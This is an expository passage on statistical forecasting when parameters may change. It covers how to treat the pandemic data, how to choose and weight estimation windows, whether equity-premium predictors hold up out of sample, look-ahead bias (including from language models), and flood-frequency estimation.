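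Models with drifting variances, like Stock and Watson's for inflation, cannot easily do the same. In that model a typical quarterly step multiplies the variance by about 1.6, so multiplying it by 4,900 would take 18 such steps in a row. Even if the estimated variance jumped, it would stay implausibly high for years, as Schorfheide and Song point out. Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens solved this by adding one-off outliers that do not affect the later variance.

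Dropping the pandemic months and down-weighting them lead to similar central forecasts but very different error bands. A model estimated without data from the spring of 2020 produces bands suited to calmer times. Lenza and Primiceri showed this with a scenario from the June 2020 consensus of professional forecasters, in which unemployment fell to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. Without the pandemic months, the bands for consumer spending over the next few months were implausibly narrow. They wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but weakened this to "may underestimate" in the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022). Unemployment fell much further than the consensus forecast, to 6.7% at the end of 2020 and 3.9% a year later.

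The width of the error bands in Lenza and Primiceri's own model depends on how quickly s returns to 1. Data up to May 2020 contained no information about the speed of this return, so they assumed that the excess over 1 would shrink by about 20% a month. Starting from 20 in May, s would be about 5 in December and 2.3 the following May. When Schorfheide and Song tried the method in their own model with more data, the estimated decay was slow and the bands were unreasonably wide in hindsight. Neither treatment reliably produced good error bands, although both kept the pandemic data from distorting the coefficient estimates.

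A compromise is to use the data to choose how much of each extreme month to ignore. Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* gives each such month its own extra term, which can absorb all, some or none of that month's movement. In his application, the best setting absorbed most but not all of the movement.

### A temporary shock or a changed parameter

Dropping or down-weighting the pandemic months makes sense if the coefficients were the same before and after them. If the coefficients changed for good in March 2020, only the months since then reflected the new conditions, and a forecaster who dropped them lost the most useful data. A commuter has the same problem after a week of very slow trips. Those trips should be left out of next month's forecast if snow caused them, but they are the best guide to it if the city closed a lane, and the trip times look much the same in either case.

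Lenza and Primiceri said in 2020 that it would take a much longer run of data to tell whether the shocks would spread through the economy in the usual way. Schorfheide and Song's results from July 2020 suggest that the old coefficients were still usable, since forecasts based on them were about as accurate as those of professionals, who were free to change their minds. But matching the professionals is a modest standard, and the last forecasts were made in August 2021, well before inflation peaked. Schorfheide and Song's recommendation to use all the data after June 2020 is sensible partly because it lets the coefficients change as new data arrive if the old values no longer hold.

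### Where the estimation data should start

After a lasting change, the forecaster has to decide how much of the older data to keep. Pesaran and Timmermann proved that older data help most when the change was small and recent and the data became noisier afterwards. With 80 trips before the lane closure, 20 after it and a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, an average of all 100 trips and an average of the last 20 both had an expected squared error of 0.050 (in units of the noise variance, and not counting the noise in the next trip). If the noise before the closure had half the later standard deviation, the error from using all the trips would fall to 0.044, and if it had twice the later standard deviation, the error would rise to 0.074. If the noise increased but the average stayed the same, the forecaster should keep all the old data.

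The size and date of a change are hard to estimate, so Pesaran and Timmermann proposed two methods that require neither. The first is a form of cross-validation that, unlike leave-one-out, forecasts each observation only from earlier data. The forecaster sets aside the last 25% of the record and tries many start dates for the data. For each start date, she forecasts every observation in the set-aside period, using the data from that start date up to the time of the forecast. She then uses the start date with the smallest mean squared forecast error for the real forecast. The second method averages the forecasts from every possible start date, subject to a minimum window length.

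They tested the methods on simulated data in which a variable depends on its own previous value and on that of a second variable. Any change in the simulated process comes after observation 75. The table gives mean squared forecast errors relative to those of a model estimated on all 100 observations.

| What changes | Data after the estimated break only | Start date from cross-validation | Average over all start dates |
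|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Slope on own past value, 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Slope on the other variable, 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Slope on the other variable, 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the noise, 1 to 4 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

All three methods lose little accuracy when nothing changes. Dating the break works best for the large change in slope, which is easy to find, and averaging works best for the smaller one. When only the noise increases, the break-dating method sometimes discards useful data, and its error is 21% higher than it would be with no allowance for a break.

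Cross-validation was at a disadvantage here because every window it could choose contained some data from before the change. It needed 25 observations for scoring and at least 10 for estimation, so its latest possible start date was observation 65. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried giving more weight to start dates that had produced good forecasts. With the larger change in slope, this method had a relative error of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the equal average, at least partly because it had the same limit on start dates.

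A forecaster who chooses a start date also assumes that newer data are always more relevant. If a parameter changes and later returns to about its old value, as happened with US inflation, the oldest data can be more useful than data from the middle of the record.

### Giving old observations less weight

A forecaster can also keep all the data and give older observations less weight. Averaging over start dates does this because the latest observations are in every window and the first is in only one. *Exponential down-weighting* does it directly, by multiplying the weight by a fixed factor less than one for each step back in time.

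With a factor of 0.95, the commuter's latest trip gets a weight of about 5%, the one before it 4.75%, and the twentieth most recent 1.9%. The 80 trips from before the lane closure together get 35%, compared with 80% in a plain average. If the true average rose from 41 minutes to 45 at the closure, the expected estimate is

0.35 × 41 + 0.65 × 45 = 43.6 minutes

whereas the plain average of all 100 trips would be 41.8. In exchange, the estimate is noisier. Its variance is that of a plain average of just under 40 trips, although it uses 100. This is the same calculation as the updating rule for trend inflation, with w = 0.05.

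If the forecaster knows when the change happened and how large it was, she can calculate the best weights. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal forecasts in the presence of structural breaks*, showed that after a sudden break all observations from the same side of it should get the same weight. For an average with equal noise on both sides, the old observations together should get

(s²/n₂) / (D² + s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

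For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the 80 old trips combined get 40% of the weight and the 20 new ones get 60%, so each new trip counts six times as much as an old one. The expected squared error is 0.030. The best single window also gave the old trips 40% of the weight, but it used only 13 of them, so its estimate was noisier and its expected squared error was 0.040.

The next table compares the methods on the same 100 trips. The average over windows uses every window length from the last 10 trips to all 100.

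| True shift (s = 1) | All 100 trips | Last 20 only | Average over windows | Down-weighting by 0.95 | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 1.00 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.297 | 0.152 | 0.048 |

When the shift is small, averaging and down-weighting do nearly as well as the best weights, and neither uses the shift's date or size. When the shift is one standard deviation, they do much worse than dropping the old trips, but a shift that large is also easier to notice. The factor of 0.95 also has to be chosen, and choosing it by its results over the whole record is look-ahead, just as it is for a window length.

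Down-weighting old data is a poor response to a temporary shock. In May 2020, it would have put the most weight on the months that Lenza and Primiceri weighted least.

### How large a break must be before it is worth modelling

Boot and Pick (2020), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, built a test around a threshold like the one-standard-error rule for dropping old data. It tests whether a change is large enough for modelling it to improve the forecast, rather than just whether the change is larger than zero, as an ordinary break test does.

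In Boot and Pick's test for whether modelling a break improves forecasts, the observed difference between the averages before and after a known break date has to exceed about 2.65 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. If the date is unknown, the true change has to be larger before modelling it helps, because using the wrong date adds error. Boot and Pick applied their test to many macroeconomic series and found that breaks relevant to forecasting were much rarer than ordinary tests suggest.

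As with ordinary break tests, failing to reject the null hypothesis is not a good reason to use all the past data. Boot and Pick also propose combining the two forecasts, with weights that depend on the test statistic, so that forecasters don't have to choose between them.

### A rule that keeps the longest stable window

Every day, banks must choose how much history to use when they estimate how much they could lose on their investments. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, use the longest window of past data that passes a stability check. They estimate the risk from a long window and from each shorter one inside it, and compare how well the two estimates fit the data in the shorter window. If the long window's estimate fits much worse in any comparison, they reject the long window. To decide what counts as much worse, they resample the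 shorter window's data many times and measure how much the fit varies by chance. They normally set the limit at the 90th percentile of that variation.

One of their examples has 250 observations before a break and 250 after it, and the forecaster can use either all 500 or only the last 250. For an average, the gap in fit is a quarter of the squared difference between the old and new averages. With independent data, the 90% limit corresponds to a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. In this two-window case, the rule therefore requires a larger difference to reject the old data than an ordinary 5% test does. A long window has more chances to fail when it is compared with many short ones.

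Li and colleagues applied the rule to daily losses on the S&P 500 index. They forecast the loss that the market should exceed on only a small fraction of days, and the average loss on those days. The table gives a combined score for both forecasts, averaged over each period, where lower is better. The older stability rule, by Huang and Wang, sets its limit with a formula instead of resampling.

| Period | New rule | Older rule | Last 250 days | Last 750 days | All data |
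|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| Pandemic | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

The new rule did best over the whole period, but not in any of the three episodes. The older rule reacted more sharply in 2008 and 2020, which helped, although Li and colleagues think it overreacts to temporary shocks. In 2025 a fixed window of about three years was slightly better than either rule. The older rule's results depend on a constant that the user has to set, and Li and colleagues used a value ten times smaller here than in their simulated risk forecasts.

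In those simulations, the new rule gained most when the average jumped. After a single jump, its excess loss was 5.0, compared with 7.8 for a 250-day window. When the average followed a random walk, the 250-day window did slightly better, with an excess loss of 4.9 against 5.4 for the new rule. With slow random drift, there is no clear point at which the old data stop being useful, and searching for one adds noise.

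### Choosing a window when the parameter drifts

For steady drift, the best window is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the commuter's true average rises by g minutes per trip. An average of the last R trips is then too low for the next one by g(R + 1)/2, so its expected squared error is

g²(R + 1)²/4 + s²/R

With g = 0.1 and s = 8, the best window is 23 trips, with a squared error of 4.2. Using all 100 trips would give an error of 26, and using only the last 10 would give 6.7. If the drift were half as fast, the best window would be 37 trips, so the choice is not very sensitive to the speed of the drift.

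In practice the drift is unknown and may not be steady. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, start with a long pilot window and fit a model in which each coefficient changes along a straight line. The end of that line is a noisy estimate of the coefficient's current value, with little bias if the drift is smooth. They use these estimates to make a reference forecast, then choose the window whose ordinary forecast is closest to it.

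Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extended this to forecasts from factors, which are a few indexes that summarise a large set of economic series. The forecaster has to estimate the factors too, and their relation to the underlying series can also drift. In simulations with 100 series and 100 periods, when the coefficients drifted, his method reduced the root mean squared forecast error to 0.57 times that of a forecast using the full sample. Inoue, Jin and Rossi's method, which treats the factors as known, reduced it to 0.69. After a sudden break, which his theory doesn't cover, the figures were 0.46 and 0.55. With constant coefficients, his method was 2–4% worse than using the full sample, and this loss almost disappeared in longer samples.

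These gains are large partly because the simulated changes are large. In the sudden break, the slope rises from 1 to 3 and the intercept from 1 to 5, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After a change of that size, almost any method that drops old data would forecast better than one that uses the full sample. The simulations therefore show that the method makes forecasts only slightly less accurate when the parameters stay constant, but they are weak evidence of how much it would improve forecasts of real economic data.

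### Rolling and expanding windows before and after the pandemic

Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, forecast US inflation from more than 120 monthly series with rolling and expanding windows. Their method, BAR, sets most coefficients to zero. The table gives its root mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression with one past value, so a ratio below 1 means BAR was more accurate.

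| Forecasts for | Months ahead | Rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1990–2019 | 12 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| 2020–2021 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2020–2021 | 12 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 2022–2025 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2022–2025 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Cubadda and colleagues say that the two kinds of window lead to identical conclusions before the pandemic. That is true of forecasts one month ahead, but twelve months ahead BAR went from about as accurate as the autoregression to 37% worse. The mean absolute error was only 7% worse, so a few very large forecast errors probably caused most of the difference.

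Many of the other ratios are similar because the rolling and expanding windows overlap so much. The data start in 1960, and the rolling window covers 30 years for forecasts up to 2000 and 41 years after that, so the two windows contained nearly the same months around 1990 and again around 2001. They differed more in 2020–21. BAR's ratio was then much better with the expanding window one and six months ahead, but slightly worse three and twelve months ahead. Two years that include the pandemic are too few for a general conclusion.

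The ratios compare BAR with an autoregression, not one window with the other, so they cannot show which window is better for forecasting inflation. By 2022 the rolling window had dropped almost all of the 1970s, when inflation had last been as high, while the expanding window still included them. BAR's ratio twelve months ahead in 2022–25 was slightly better in the expanding window. This could be because the old data had become useful again, or because the autoregression was weaker in that window.

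## Forecasts of US stock returns, in hindsight and with only earlier data

The *equity premium* is the return on the stock market, including dividends, minus the interest rate on a safe short-term investment such as a Treasury bill. In the US it averaged 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points. The simplest forecast for next year is the average premium over all past years. Even after 134 years, that average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but it is the only parameter the forecaster has to estimate.

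Economists have tried since at least 1920 to improve on the average with predictors such as the dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends as a percentage of share prices. The usual tool is a *predictive regression*:

premium(t) = a + b × x(t−1) + ε(t)

where x is the predictor. When prices are low relative to dividends, shares may be cheap, in which case later returns should be higher and b should be positive. Most of the evidence for such relations came from estimates of b that used the whole record. An investor in 1950 had no such estimate.

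### Regressions that lose to the historical average

In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2004) tested how well investors could have forecast the premium with the data they had at the time. For each year they estimated a and b from earlier years only, made a forecast, and compared it with the average premium up to that date. Of 51 regressions on annual data, 46 had a larger root mean squared error than the historical average. The gain from the few exceptions was too small to cover even modest trading costs. Goyal and Welch had expected the regressions to do at least as well as the average, because many of the test years were years in which economists had discovered the predictors.

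Welch and Goyal (2007), the published version under the same title, extended the data to 2005. With the added years, most of the predictors were no longer statistically significant, even over the full record. The earlier significance of many of them had depended on the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–75.

### Out-of-sample R²

The ordinary R² of a regression is the share of the variance that it explains in the data used to fit it. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use a version for forecasts:

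out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the regression forecasts) / (sum of squared errors of the historical average)

The regression forecast and the average both use only data from before the date being forecast. The ordinary R² can't fall below zero, because least squares could always set the slope to zero. The out-of-sample R² is negative whenever the regression forecasts are less accurate than the average.

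In this invented record, the dividend yield is either 3% or 5%, so the regression forecast is the average premium in the years with the same yield. All figures are percentages.

| Year | Dividend yield | Premium | Regression on earlier years | Average of earlier years | Regression on all six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | | | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | | | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | | | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | | | 8 |
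| 5 | 3 | −4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Over all six years, the premium averages 4% after a low yield and 8% after a high one, so the full-sample slope is 2 and the ordinary R² is 10%. But the slope estimated from the first four years is −2, and from the first five it is zero. The regression forecasts for years 5 and 6 have squared errors of 144 each, or 288 in total. The squared errors of the historical average total 244, so the out-of-sample R² is −18%. With full-sample estimates, the squared errors for the same two years would total 128 for the regression and 200 for the average, an apparent improvement of 36%.

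The estimated slope went from −2 to 2. The true slope may have been 2 all along, with noise distorting the early estimates, or it may have been negative at first and then changed. Economists disagree about which explanation fits the real data.

### Restrictions from theory

Campbell and Thompson replied to Goyal and Welch that no sensible investor would use a slope with the wrong sign. In the early 1930s share prices were low relative to earnings, but the slope estimated up to then was negative, so the regression forecast a negative premium and did badly. Campbell and Thompson replaced slopes with the wrong sign and negative forecasts of the premium with zero. In the invented record, these restrictions change the forecast for year 5 from 8% to 6% and raise the out-of-sample R² from −18% to zero. In the real data, they never reduced accuracy and almost always improved it.

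For ratios of dividends, earnings or book value to share prices, theory can also give the size of the slope. If dividends grow at a constant rate and the price-dividend ratio stays the same, the return on shares equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate. A yield one percentage point higher then means a return one percentage point higher, so forecasters don't have to estimate the slope from past returns. The table gives the range of monthly out-of-sample R² for several of these ratios.

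| Restriction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.66% | 0.32% |
| No wrong-signed slopes or negative forecasts | −0.45% | 0.43% |
| Slope of 1 and intercept of 0 | 0.24% | 0.97% |

A slope of exactly 1 is almost certainly wrong, but Campbell and Thompson point out that a false restriction can still improve forecasts if it reduces variance by more than it adds in bias. Forecasters sometimes keep data from before a break for the same reason.

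These R² values are tiny, but Campbell and Thompson argue that investors should compare them with the square of the market's Sharpe ratio, which is the average premium divided by its standard deviation. For an investor who balances average return against variance, using the predictor raises the average gain over Treasury bills by a proportion of roughly

R² / (Sharpe ratio)²

The monthly Sharpe ratio since 1871 is 0.108, or 1.2% when squared. An R² of 0.43% is about 36% of that, so it raises the average gain by about 36%, or 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with fairly typical risk aversion. Part of that is a reward for taking more risk. After allowing for the risk and limiting how much the investor can borrow, Campbell and Thompson often found a benefit worth half a percentage point a year or more, before trading costs. A large R² would be suspicious, because many investors would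 already have used it to get rich.

The restrictions also involve some hindsight. Campbell and Thompson describe the right sign as the one theory predicts, "estimated over the full sample". This probably makes little difference for the ratios of earnings and dividends to prices, since value investors already believed in the 1930s that cheap shares earn higher returns. But an investor in the early years might not have known which sign to expect for predictors with weaker theoretical support, such as the share of new financing that companies raise by issuing stock.

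### Which predictors survived

*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested the 17 original predictors and 29 newer ones from 26 papers, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer statistically significant over the full sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly when only earlier data were used. At most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests, even though the data included the years that the original researchers had studied.

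*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, reports results for each predictor using data to 2020. It lists 54 tests, some of which use the same predictor at different frequencies. The full-sample slope was significant at the 10% level or better in 15 tests, and in 7 of those the out-of-sample R² was also significantly positive. These seven tests involve only five predictors, including the Treasury-bill rate and the ratio of business investment to capital. In seven other tests, the forecasts significantly beat the average although the full-sample slope was not significant. Welch and colleagues advise ignoring those, and with 54 tests a few are bound to succeed by chance.

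The next table gives the slope in each half of the record for some well-known predictors. The last two use quarterly data, and the others use monthly data.

| Predictor | Slope, first half | Slope, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends to price | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.12% |
| Earnings to price | 0.97 | 0.04 | −1.24% |
| Book value to price | 1.02 | −0.02 | −1.35% |
| Treasury-bill rate | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.14% |
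| Investment to capital | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Consumption relative to wealth and income | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |

All six estimated slopes were closer to zero in the second half, including those of the two predictors that beat the average. The relations may have weakened, but estimated slopes should shrink in later data even if the true slopes never change, because economists publish the predictors that fit best, and noise usually makes the best fit look stronger than the true relation.

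### Noisy estimates or changed parameters

A real and constant relation can still produce useless forecasts. Using the predictor lowers the expected squared error by b² times the variance of x. Estimating b from n observations with noise variance s² raises it by about s²/n. With a constant slope, then, the predictor improves the forecast only if

b² × var(x) > s²/n

or, put differently, if b is larger than its own standard error. The same threshold decides whether to drop old data after a break. It also means that the true R² has to exceed about 1/n, so a predictor that explains 2% of the variance of annual returns needs about 50 years of data before it improves the forecasts. The approximation assumes that x stays within its usual range. In the 1990s dividend yields fell to unusually low levels, and an error in b then did more damage.

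A useless predictor has a slightly negative out-of-sample R² on average, because the forecaster estimates a slope whose true value is zero. Campbell and Thompson therefore note that an out-of-sample R² of zero is weak evidence that a relation exists. In a 2005 draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, they also showed that a predictor with a genuine and stable slope is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period.

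Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, go further and argue that full-sample tests are usually more credible evidence that a relation exists. With the right critical values, both kinds of test give equally few false alarms when there is no relation. But an out-of-sample test discards information, because it scores forecasts for only part of the record and uses slopes estimated from even less of it, so it is more likely to miss a real relation. Full-sample tests also have limited power. With 80 years of data, a test at the 5% level would detect a predictor with a true R² of 2% only about a quarter of the time.

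Inoue and Kilian also argue that, contrary to common belief, replaying history does not protect against *data mining*, the practice of trying many predictors and reporting the best. A researcher whose predictor forecasts poorly in the replay can try another and run the replay again. The same problem arises when several researchers each try one predictor and journals publish only the successes. In the journal version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) conclude that neither data mining nor ignored structural change in the absence of predictability plausibly explains why full-sample tests find relations more often than replays do.

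Welch and Goyal accept that full-sample estimation is more efficient if the model is right and its parameters are constant, but they doubt that these conditions hold. They treat forecasts from earlier data as a diagnostic check for a regression that already fits the full record, though any such check loses power when the model was right all along. Their best evidence is that most of the regressions did poorly late in the record, when the estimates should have been most precise. If noisy early estimates were the main problem, the regressions should have done worst at the start, when there were few data.

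Campbell and Thompson found the same pattern for ratios to share prices, such as the dividend yield, even with their restrictions. The ratios forecast best in 1927–56 and worst in 1980–2005, although those based on earnings still beat the historical average in monthly data. The slope on the dividend yield could plausibly have changed, because companies began to return more cash to shareholders by buying back shares, so a low yield no longer meant that shareholders received little. But one episode also has a large influence on the 1980–2005 results. In the late 1990s the regressions forecast very low returns, prices kept rising for several years, and the low returns came only after 2000.

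Much of the disagreement is about two different questions. A full-sample test of b = 0 checks whether a relation existed, assuming its slope was constant. An out-of-sample R² shows whether a forecaster with only the earlier data could have profited from it. A relation can exist but be too weak to use, either at all or until another 50 years of data are available. Neither result is enough for an investor who wants to forecast next year, because the slope also has to stay the same next year.

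### Choosing when the test begins

Researchers who replay history have to choose the date of the first forecast. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, showed how much this choice can affect the result. They studied a standard test that subtracts the regression's total squared error from that of the historical average and divides by the noise variance. If the predictor is useless and the first forecast comes after a share r of the record, the result in a long record behaves like

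√(1 − r) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log r

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first term averages zero. The second is the average cost of estimating an unnecessary slope. For a test that begins a fifth of the way through the record, it is −1.6, so the regression's total squared error is higher by 1.6 times the noise variance on average.

The critical value takes this cost into account, so the test can find a relation even when the forecasts did worse than the average. With two useless predictors instead of one, the 5% critical value is

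2 × [log r − √(1 − r) × log 0.1]

If the first forecast comes after a tenth of the record, this equals −0.24. A regression whose forecasts were slightly worse than the average would then count as significant evidence of a relation. That conclusion about the relation is correct, but an investor might easily mistake it for proof that the forecasts would have been useful.

The formulas hold only for a starting date fixed in advance. With one useless predictor, a researcher who tries every date between 10% and 90% of the record and reports the best result will find it significant at the 5% level about 15% of the time. With five useless predictors, the figure is nearly 22%. The same problem can arise without a deliberate search if different researchers happen to choose different dates. Late starting dates produce the most false positives, because a few lucky years can dominate a short test. A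 real relation is easiest to detect with an early start, even though the first forecasts then come from very noisy estimates.

Hansen and Timmermann corrected for the search by calculating how often the best result over all dates would be that good by chance. With one predictor, the smallest p-value must be below about 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. In monthly US returns for 1926–2010, the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, looked useful if the test began at almost any time from the early 1950s to the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. The dividend yield had a p-value below 0.1% and remained significant.

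That result for the dividend yield need not contradict Goyal and Welch, because the two tests measure different things. Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the slope was zero, using critical values that allow for estimation error. Goyal and Welch mainly tested whether the forecasts were more accurate. The studies also used different sample periods and data frequencies, so their results may not differ only because of the tests.

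### Accuracy that changes while the parameters do not

The regressions forecast worse in later years, but this does not by itself show that their slopes changed. A break in a parameter is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in a model's accuracy relative to a benchmark such as the historical average, just as Rossi points out for the model's own errors.

Suppose the slope on the dividend yield is always 3, the forecaster knows this, and the noise in the annual premium always has a standard deviation of 18 points. If the yield has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the regression's expected squared error is 6% lower than that of always forecasting the long-run average premium. If the yield's standard deviation then falls to 0.5 points, the advantage falls to 0.7%, so the yield becomes almost useless as a predictor even though no parameter of the regression has changed.

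A break can also leave the relative accuracy of two forecasts unchanged. For example, one forecast could come from a regression with no intercept and the other could always be zero, in periods when the predictor equals 1. At first the true slope is 1, and the estimated slope is right on average with a standard error of 1. Both forecasts then have an expected squared error of 1, apart from unavoidable noise. Later the true slope falls to 0.6. The estimate still averages 1 because it comes from older data, but these data are less noisy than before, so its standard error is only 0.45. The expected squared error is now 0.4² + 0.45², or about 0.36, for the regression and 0.6², or 0.36, for the zero forecast. The two are still equally accurate because the bias from the break offsets the gain in precision.

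In 2010, Giacomini and Rossi proposed the *fluctuation test*, which tracks relative accuracy directly. The analyst takes the difference between the two methods' squared errors in each period and averages it over a rolling window of, say, ten years. She then divides each average by its standard error and compares the largest result with a critical value that accounts for searching many windows. If one method's squared error is lower by 2 for ten years and higher by 2 for the next ten, the overall average difference is zero and an ordinary test finds no difference. The rolling averages go from 2 to −2, which the fluctuation test can detect if the noise is not too large.

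Rossi used the gap between UK and US interest rates to forecast the pound–dollar exchange rate, and compared the results with a random walk, which always forecasts no change. Over the whole test period, the mean squared forecast errors were almost identical, and ordinary tests showed no significant difference. But the fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecasts were better in the mid-1980s, though not afterwards.

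Rossi tested six predictors of the annual equity premium with 20-year rolling windows. None significantly beat the historical average at any time. Most beat a random-walk benchmark for a while, especially in the 1950s, but that is a lower standard. Later work with monthly data, however, found short periods in which predictors beat the historical average.

Allan Timmermann has suggested that such periods end because investors notice the pattern. If a high dividend yield reliably signals high returns, investors buy when the yield is high, push up prices and remove the pattern. Rossi cites a study of trading rules whose performance disappeared soon after publication. This fits Timmermann's explanation, but it could also have happened if the rules had only looked good by chance. In either case, forecasters have reason to expect a newly published relation to be weaker in future than in the data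 used to find it.

### Hindsight in the data and the design

An out-of-sample test can use later data even when every regression slope is estimated from earlier years. One predictor that Welch and Goyal tested measures how much people consume relative to their wealth and income. Its inventors had estimated the weights on wealth and income from the whole record, so even its value for 1960 depended on data from later decades. Welch and Goyal therefore built a second version that used only the data up to each forecast date.

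The US Bureau of Economic Analysis redefined several of the series underlying this predictor in 2003. Campbell and Thompson had reported better forecasts from the predictor in earlier drafts, and they attributed the decline to the revisions and the extra years of data. They used the revised series but acknowledged that investors might not have had those figures at the time.

Researchers usually choose the predictors, the assets to forecast and the length of the estimation window after they have become familiar with the whole record, so a test that uses only earlier data can still depend on hindsight. In *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, Cooper and Gulen (2006) tried many combinations of these choices and found that small changes often determined whether returns looked predictable. They then replaced the real predictors with random numbers and searched again. Depending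 on the data and the measure, the best combination with random numbers from a single search produced 40–96% as much predictability as the best combination with real predictors. The best from 15–20 searches produced between 65% and more than 100% as much.

They also simulated an investor who had to make these choices from past data alone. In this test, two of their three data sets showed no predictability, and the third showed a little, but only before trading costs. The test is closer to what an investor could have done than one that uses predictors chosen in hindsight, although its candidate predictors were still ones that later researchers had made famous.

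A researcher can introduce look-ahead bias even if they try only one model. *Unintended look-ahead bias in out-of-sample forecasting* (Yae, 2024) considers a forecaster who uses intuition to design a good model at the first attempt. If that intuition comes from patterns in the test years, nobody could have had it when those years began, and the test exaggerates the model's accuracy. Correcting for the number of models tried does not help, because there was only one. The whole form of the model may depend on a few memorable years, such as 1973–75, whereas the hindsight baseline for Metaculus questions was a single number.

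Language models make this problem much worse. Suppose an analyst gives a language model the financial news from August 2008 and asks it to forecast stock returns for the next three months. If the model's training text included later years, its parameters contain information about the crash that autumn. Telling it to ignore everything after August does not remove that information. Hiding names and dates may not be enough, because the remaining details can identify the period. Good results in this test could come from skill at interpreting news, memory of what happened, or both.

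One remedy is to use models trained only on text from before each forecast date. This requires a separate model for every date or period, and less text is available for the earlier ones. The other is to score only forecasts for months after the training text ends. For forecasts of the whole market with a true monthly R² of 0.5%, the expected t-statistic after n months is about √(0.005 × n), which takes 768 months, or 64 years, to reach 1.96. A language model with training text up to the end of 2025 has only eleven complete months of later returns so far. Forecasts for thousands of individual stocks provide more observations, but stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a few months of them provide much less information than the same number of independent observations would.

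## River floods and the assumption of a constant risk

An engineer who designs a levee has to forecast decades ahead from a record of the river's highest flow each year, which grows by only one observation a year. Many levees and floodplain maps use the *100-year flood*, the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. The name is misleading because such floods can come in consecutive years, and the chance of at least one in a century is 63%.

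If a river has a 1% chance each year of rising high enough to flood a house, the house has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26). If the true yearly chance is 2%, the figure is 45%. If that chance rises evenly from 1% to 2% over the 30 years, the figure is about 36%.

### From yearly maximum flows to a 1% flood

Few rivers have records long enough to count 100-year floods, so engineers fit a distribution to the yearly maxima and use it to extrapolate to rarer floods. US engineers follow federal guidelines known as Bulletin 17C, which use the log-Pearson Type III distribution. It has three parameters: the average m, the standard deviation s and the skew of the logarithms of the flows. The flood with a given yearly chance is

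log(flow) = m + K × s

where K depends on the chance and the skew. With no skew, K is 2.33 for a 1% chance and 2.05 for a 2% chance.

Take a river with 50 years of data, an m of 3 in base-10 logarithms (a typical yearly maximum of 1,000 cubic metres per second) and an s of 0.2. Its estimated 100-year flood is about 2,900 cubic metres per second. With n years of data and no skew, the standard error of the logarithm is

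s × √((1 + K²/2)/n)

or 0.27s here. The 95% interval runs from about 2,300 to 3,700 cubic metres per second. If the estimates of m and s happen to be exactly right, a levee built for the lower figure has a yearly chance of nearly 4% of being too low, and one built for the higher figure has a chance of about 0.2%.

That error comes from estimation alone. The US Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) points out that the method also assumes the average, variance and skew stay the same over time. If m rises by 0.27s, every flood becomes 13% larger and the annual chance of exceeding the old 100-year flood doubles from 1% to 2%. This rise is no larger than the standard error of the estimate, so an engineer could easily miss it.

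### The argument over whether stationarity is dead

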